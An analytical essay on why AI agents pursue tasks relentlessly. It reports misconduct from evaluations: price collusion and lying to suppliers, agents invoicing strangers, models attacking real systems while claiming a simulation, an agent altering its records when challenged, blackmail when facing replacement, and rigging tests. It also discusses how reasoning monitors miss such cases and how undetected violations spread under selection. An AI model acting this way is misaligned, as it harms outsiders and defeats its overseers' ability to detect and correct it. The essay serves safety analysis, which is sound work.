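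Fable 5 recognized that its conduct was wrong. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that does serious harm.

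In later releases, honesty is even more clearly separate from skill. GPT-6 Sol earned 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol and was the first GPT model that Andon Labs saw lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Astra earned slightly more than GPT-6 Sol and didn't lie. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. It earned less than Opus 5 in the solo test, but rejecting collusion can't be the reason, because cartels are impossible in that test.

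### Running businesses with real money

A simulation rewards a model for understanding how its designers think a business works. Agents have done far worse with real customers.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each of seven agents got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it, so it instead invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them unwanted emails. Almost all the agents chose to sleep most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. The agents disregarded other people's interests but were neither persistent nor competent.

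Andon Labs ran a stricter test in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business and rules that banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money over 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a funeral programme printing service that made two sales and lost $503. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

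Three days is a short time to build a business, and a human might have lost money too. But these tests make it hard to treat a Vending-Bench score as a measure of general business ability. They also show that an agent can come first by doing very little when the other agents do badly.

### Security exercises that reached real systems

To test whether models could help with cyberattacks, developers give them exercises, such as finding a hidden piece of information on a practice network. In several of these exercises in 2026, models acted against computers that were not part of the exercise.

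OpenAI disclosed one such incident on 21 July, in which several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

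In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The same outside partner built all the exercises. The incidents covered seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, so these agents could stay on task for long periods.

Three of the models involved treated the evidence about their surroundings quite differently:

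- Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software to the public and got into a real company's database, while repeatedly writing that everything was simulated.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target.
- An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a copy. It stopped its attack when it realised its mistake.

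Anthropic warns against taking too much comfort from the research model's decision to stop. When researchers restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued its attack most of the time.

AISI, the British institute that had compared how often models cheat in cybersecurity tests, found another incident in July. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used deception to try to get harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

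Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions happened in one of its 35 runs (3%), so the other nine runs with such actions must have been among Mythos 5's 43 (about 21%). The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

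AISI thinks the agents acted as they did to complete the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, much as contradictory programming tests increased GPT-5's cheating. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought models with safety training would need that instruction.

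### Recklessness and biased reasoning

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Its models had written that the internet was simulated, and the company assumed they believed it. It has since said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

Its later assessment identifies two problems that had appeared in milder forms in earlier models. One is recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The other is biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on.

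To test for biased reasoning, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results that the model had seen during its incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to conclude that they were looking at a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to complete.

The researchers also restarted the run from various points and edited the text to make it clearer that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded better to similar edits and attacked much less often when the text contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

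This is the best evidence that the problem was recklessness rather than an honest mistake. If an agent thinks there is a 95% chance that it is in a simulation, and its action would do £1 million of damage in the real world, the expected damage is £50,000. An agent that took this risk seriously would become more cautious as the chance of a real target rose, but Mythos 5 mostly didn't.

A model's biased reasoning can also mislead other systems. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated. Other safeguards would have blocked the incident, but the exercises had left them out.

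Anthropic says that in the four incidents it assessed, its models acted alone, never hid evidence and had no aim beyond the exercise. In AISI's tests, however, an agent running Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it, and one agent offered to collaborate with others. Still, neither organisation describes an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The agents were trying to solve the exercise they were given, with too little regard for anyone outside it.

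### Measuring recklessness in newer models

Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as a test, including a faulty exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. OpenAI built a similar test after the Hugging Face incident, and its *GPT-6 Astra* gives results for two of its models, with GPT-5.6 Sol running without its usual safeguards. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) put models in control of a simulated delivery robot that had a gun among its tools, and had a protester block its way.

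| Test | Reckless behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: exercise with no permitted solution | Severely harmful action | Mythos 5 about 80%; Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30% |
| OpenAI: difficult or impossible task | Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%; GPT-6 Astra 0% |
| Kezin and colleagues: blocked delivery | Shooting the protester | GPT-5.6 70%; Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra 0% |

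The rates aren't comparable across rows, but newer models did better in each test. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs, and a model that never did so in 30 runs could still have a true rate of nearly 10%. In 20 of 30 runs of another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker. That might show poor judgement about force, but it isn't clearly recklessness, because the model may have been trying to protect the worker rather than its delivery.

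Whether the 30% is alarming depends on what the newer Claude models believed. They took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Models that would stop in the real world could produce the same figure as models that would talk themselves into continuing, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result outside the test.

### Models that suspect a test

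A model that suspects it is in a simulation can behave worse or better than it would in real use. Fable 5 considered skipping a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway", and this kind of reasoning makes a model look worse than it might be with real customers. A model that expects an examiner to be watching may instead behave better.

Suspicion can also make a model less capable. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and remembered details from a paper about it. The model suspected a setup when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale prices and finished 12th. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the test includes dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies.

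Anthropic tries to measure this awareness by examining a model's internal activity during safety audits. Reviewers judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company doesn't report whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The low rates for the newest models in the delivery test could therefore partly reflect their skill at recognising tests.

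### What ability and training each explain

Long tasks require persistence. The best Vending-Bench models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, and an agent that drifted away from the business would earn little. This counts against the rigidity answer, at least for the persistence part of relentless goal pursuit, because a model can hold one goal through thousands of messages and still have the broad abilities of a general-purpose language model.

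Indifference is much less closely related to ability. The most successful agents weren't always the least scrupulous, which counts against the simplest form of the outcomes answer. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, and did so without lying. Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 but didn't earn more than Opus 4.7. The unreleased research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but showed more concern about real-world effects. These comparisons cover only a handful of models and can't isolate a cause.

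Anthropic's search through its own training comes closer to doing so. The company found biased reasoning in some transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so the tasks don't seem to have rewarded it directly. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour made the bias rarer in a separate test. This drop supports the training answer, because the architecture stayed the same. Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias.

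The improvement in newer models may also be narrower than it looks. OpenAI and Anthropic built their tests after the incidents, when they knew which failure to look for. Anthropic's earlier checks hadn't revealed misalignment this severe because it had never tried mixing signs of simulation with signs of reality in an exercise with no permitted solution. A model could do well on the new tests and still be reckless in a situation that nobody has thought to test.

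Ability mainly affects how far a reckless agent gets. An agent that forgets its task after an hour can't keep up a deception for days, and one that programs poorly can't write code that a reviewer might accept. AISI notes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented the agent from succeeding, and no technical barrier would have stopped a more capable one. Training that halves the rate of reckless actions could therefore still increase total harm if the remaining reckless actions succeed more than twice as often.

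## What training and markets select for

Newer Claude and GPT models were less reckless in tests that their developers built after discovering the problem. But developers discard some of the models they train, and customers choose among those on sale. If the models that remain tend to be the relentless ones, developers will have to keep correcting for relentlessness. People often call this tendency "capability pressure", but the term is so vague that it fits almost any outcome. A formula from evolutionary biology makes the idea testable.

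### A formula for selection

The Price equation, which George Price worked out while studying how evolution shapes behaviour towards relatives, describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If offspring inherit the trait unchanged, it is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is success (an individual's number of successors) and a bar marks an average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more successors.

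Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, four of them relentless, and bases the next generation on them in proportion to their test scores. The variable z is 1 for a relentless model and 0 for the rest.

| | Violations go unnoticed | Testers detect violations |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the four relentless models | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Score of the other six | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average score | 0.54 | 0.48 |
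| Covariance | 0.24 − 0.54 × 0.4 = 0.024 | 0.18 − 0.48 × 0.4 = −0.012 |
| Change in the relentless share | 0.024 / 0.54 = +4.4 points | −0.012 / 0.48 = −2.5 points |
| New share | 44.4% | 37.5% |

If the scores stayed the same, the relentless share would be about 80% after ten rounds in the first case and 19% in the second. Small differences in score therefore have a large effect if they last.

Testers have to notice most violations, though not all, to reverse the direction of selection. If a relentless model scores 0.45 when they notice its violations and 0.60 when they don't, its average drops below 0.50 only if they notice more than two thirds. If they notice half, the relentless share still rises, to 41%.

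The equation measures the association between a trait and success, whatever the cause. A trait can spread because it helps models succeed, or because it happens to occur in models that succeed for some other reason.

### Which architectures won investment

Investment in AI research shows how misleading such an association can be. In the late 2010s, leading laboratories put much of their effort into agents that learned to play games through RL. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 in 2019, after practising for the equivalent of about 45,000 years. The demonstration was remarkable, but the system had almost no customers and could play only a version with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

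In 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which could translate, summarise and write simple programs, and began selling access to it. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, announced a further investment in January 2023, reportedly of $10 billion. Other companies also moved money and researchers into language models. An observer at that point could easily have concluded that investors were selecting against relentless goal pursuit.

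Developers then returned to RL, this time to train language models. ChatGPT had already had some RL based on human ratings. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, which had learned by RL to reason at length before answering, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training R1. RL on tasks with checkable answers soon became a standard part of training leading models.

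Single-minded training coincided with less investment for a few years and with more afterwards. Throughout, investors seem to have wanted a system that could do many useful jobs. The game-playing agents could do only a narrow range of tasks. Once systems had learned a wider range by imitation, training them for results made them more valuable. This counts against a law linking relentlessness to weakness, although the evidence comes from a few laboratories that copy each other's successes, so it includes few independent observations.

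### What graders reward

Training rewards whatever the grader scores highly. Suppose a programming task is impossible, like the tasks with contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench*. Under a pass-or-fail check, a model gets 0 if it reports the contradiction or keeps trying honestly, and 1 if it rigs the tests. Enough tasks like this will teach a model to finish by any means, even though nobody intended it.

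Now suppose the grader gives 0.3 to a model that stops and says it can't finish, and −1 to a model it catches cheating. If the grader catches a share d of the cheating, cheating scores (1 − d) − d, or 1 − 2d, on average. Reporting the problem scores higher than cheating once d is above 35%.

However, the 0.3 reward for stopping will also teach the model to abandon hard tasks that it could sometimes have solved, because an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success earns only 0.2 on average. The penalty for cheating doesn't have this effect as long as the grader never mistakes honest work for cheating. A developer who wants agents to keep trying without breaking rules should therefore put more effort into accurate penalties than into generous rewards for stopping.

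Human raters can also give too much credit for finishing a task. The law firm DLA Piper (2025), citing other researchers, notes that training on human ratings may teach a model not to refuse a task or admit that it can't do it, because either would disappoint the user. A rater who spends two minutes on an answer may well prefer a confident report of complete success to an honest account of partial failure. Raters who can also see what the agent did are more likely to score the honest account higher.

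### Agents that need no supervision

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to a person. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that such tools will lose out to agents that carry out their own decisions.

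Part of the argument is that human review limits speed. Suppose an agent takes 60 minutes to write a report and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Making the agent ten times faster cuts the total from 70 minutes to 16, but no improvement to the agent can bring it below 10. As the agent gets faster, a firm saves a larger share of the total time by dropping the check. Gwern gives the example of high-frequency trading. If a person causes half the delay in a trade, a faster program can never make the whole process more than twice as fast.

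Human help may also stop improving an AI's results. In advanced chess, where humans play with the help of engines, the humans originally improved on the engines' choices. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can match any tool by only giving answers, and it can also choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think. For instance, a medical trial that can stop early often needs far fewer patients than one with a fixed size.

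That is a good argument for letting systems choose some actions, but a much weaker one for letting them choose any action. Letting a program pick its own training examples doesn't enable it to harm a stranger. Firms let trading programs make trades without approving each one, but still limit what the programs can buy and how much.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the stronger claim that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The Vending-Bench results support the claim if "driven" means persistent, but not if it means willing to harm others, since the highest-earning model was never caught lying.

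Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Its strength depends largely on who pays for mistakes. For example, a firm might save £30 per job by dropping the human check, while the unchecked agent does £20,000 of damage in one job out of every 1,000.

- If the firm pays for the damage, this costs it £20 per job on average. It still gains £10 by dropping the check.
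- If the agent does damage twice as often, the average cost is £40, and the firm should keep the check.
- If the damage falls on strangers who never find out what caused it, the firm gains £30 per job however often it happens.

Liability law and lost customers give firms a reason to prevent their software from harming others. Firms also have a reason to prevent failures that harm themselves. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty trading software. Knight bore that loss itself, so its competitors had an obvious reason to test their own programs. But an agent that lies to a supplier, as some did in Vending-Bench, may only make its owner richer.

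Excessive caution costs money too. If an agent refuses 5% of legitimate jobs, and each refused job then takes £100 of human work, the refusals add £5 to the average cost of a job. Customers therefore have reasons to avoid both the most reckless and the most timid agents, however little they care about strangers.

### Do selfish systems win?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to produce something worse than hard-working agents. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread faster than others. AI systems plausibly meet all three, since companies adapt agents to different jobs, build new models from old code and data, and copy whatever sells.

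Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable and unlikely to be detected. Even if it rarely does so, it should earn more over time. Careful developers would then lose ground to careless ones, so making only some systems safe wouldn't be enough. Hendrycks also points out that a product that seems useful can spread as effectively as one that is useful.

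Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whatever its intentions, so the argument doesn't require malice. A male lion that kills a rival's cubs isn't trying to spread its genes, but it has more offspring as a result.

One weak point is the assumption that extra options are always an advantage. If suppliers know that an agent is willing to lie, they may demand payment in advance, and a customer whose agent breaks the law may end up in court. The covariance could be positive or negative, depending on how often people discover the lying or lawbreaking. A commenter on *AI and Evolution*, a forum post about the same argument, accepts that the point about options has some merit but thinks it may underrate group selection. A team of agents that report their mistakes to each other might outperform a team whose members hide them,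 even if hiding a mistake benefits the individual agent.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise a broader objection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that it resembles domestication more than life in the wild. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals. Cattle genes have spread so successfully because farmers bred docile, useful animals. Those genes are "selfish" in the technical sense, but it doesn't follow that the cows themselves are selfish.

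AI development also differs from natural evolution in how traits pass on. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. They borrow ideas from rival companies and sometimes replace a design entirely, so a model can differ a lot from its predecessor.

The short form of the Price equation leaves all this out because it assumes that traits pass on unchanged. The full version adds a term for changes between generations. In the example where violations went unnoticed, selection raised the relentless share from 40% to 44.4%. If further training then makes one in ten of the relentless successors careful, the share falls back to 40%. Developers can offset moderate selection pressure this way if they can tell which models need the training and the training works.

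Breeders can select only for traits they observe, however, and only while they remain in charge. Hendrycks expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, eventually including how to build the next AI, because competitors who do so will be faster and cheaper. Boudry and Friederich agree that superintelligent systems could be very dangerous if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much control developers will keep.

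The domestication argument also doesn't address instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on and acquiring resources would help with almost any goal, so a capable system might seek both without being selected to do so. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry objects that this depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. Byrnes's forecast raises much the same issue.

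### Developers' rules on unfinished tasks

Developers can also state in advance what a model should do when it can't finish a task within the rules. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its MAI models. Hennis (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that a model must fail its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. The code ranks above the policies of the business using the model, which rank above the wishes of individual users. Models must accept shutdown, leave an honest record of their actions, and stop at an agreed point unless someone authorises them to continue.

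If customers choose models by how many tasks they complete, a model that follows this rule will look worse than one that doesn't. The draft covers only MAI models, but Microsoft also hosts other companies' models. A customer tired of an agent that keeps stopping could therefore switch to one without the rule and stay with Microsoft. A law that required every developer to follow the rule would remove the advantage of models without it.

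The draft provides no evidence yet on whether such a rule changes behaviour, because Microsoft isn't using it in training. A revised version is meant to guide development from 2027.

Experiments with rules in a model's instructions have had mixed results. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025) describes a study in which models harmed people when the models' goals conflicted with a company's or when they faced replacement. Instructions such as "do not blackmail" made this less common but didn't eliminate it. Asking o3 not to cheat had no effect on one of METR's tasks. Telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests nearly ended its cheating on the simpler *ImpossibleBench* tasks.

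Unlike the others, GPT-5's instruction gives the model something acceptable to do instead. The models and tasks also differed, so this comparison can't prove that the alternative caused the different results. But letting GPT-5 pass a problem to a human also greatly reduced its cheating on harder tasks. If having an acceptable way to stop helps, Microsoft's clause is promising, because it makes failure a permitted result.

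The clause will also need a grader to enforce it. A model trained to respect the code on some tasks but rewarded for rigging tests on others will get conflicting training. Some of the code's rules are easy to enforce, such as the requirement that an agent stop at the agreed point. It's much harder to judge whether a violation was "meaningful", and a model that has learned to reason its way past evidence, as Mythos 5 did, could exploit that. Hennis advises businesses to treat the code as evidence of Microsoft's intentions, not as a safeguard, and to warn their service desks that a model that refuses to finish may be working as designed.

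### Persistence, indifference and hidden violations

Treating relentlessness as a single trait hides the difference between persistence and indifference to harm, which matters for safety. Suppose four of the ten models are persistent and score 0.60, while the other six give up easily and score 0.50. Four models are also indifferent to harm, but this doesn't affect their scores.

If three of the persistent models and one of the others are indifferent, the indifferent share rises from 40% to 43%. Indifference helps nobody, but it spreads because it occurs mostly in persistent models. If instead one of the persistent models and three of the others are indifferent, the same pressure for persistence lowers the share to 39%.

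Developers and customers select for persistence because an agent that gives up can't finish a long job. A developer can keep indifference from spreading with persistence by offering models that are both persistent and careful. GPT-6 Astra's record in Vending-Bench suggests that such models are possible.

Selection also favors indifference itself when it raises a model's score, and hidden violations differ most from visible ones in this case. Suppose testers detect every violation by two of the four relentless models and miss every violation by the other two, perhaps because those two alter their records.

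| | Score | Share at the start | After one round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations that testers detect | 0.45 | 20% | 17.6% | 3.7% |
| Violations that testers miss | 0.60 | 20% | 23.5% | 64.9% |
| No violations | 0.50 | 60% | 58.8% | 31.4% |

A developer that counted only detected violations would see them almost disappear, while the share of models that break rules rose from 40% to nearly 69%. METR gave the same warning about penalising only the cheating a monitor can catch.

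The example is more pessimistic than reality because its testers never improve. Developers sometimes find old violations in their records, as Anthropic did, and others are discovered once they affect outsiders. But a violation that goes undiscovered for a year counts as a success during that year, and the developer may already have trained a successor on the model's work.

A developer could use its own records to find out which traits selection favors. It would measure persistence and indifference separately in every candidate version of a model, using tests that weren't part of training, and record which versions it kept and how widely customers adopted them. It could then use the Price equation to calculate how each trait covaries with success. If persistence covaried positively with success and indifference had no covariance with it, developers could keep building more persistent agents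 without selecting for harmful ones. If indifference covaried positively with success only for violations that the original graders missed, finding those violations would do more good than writing more rules.
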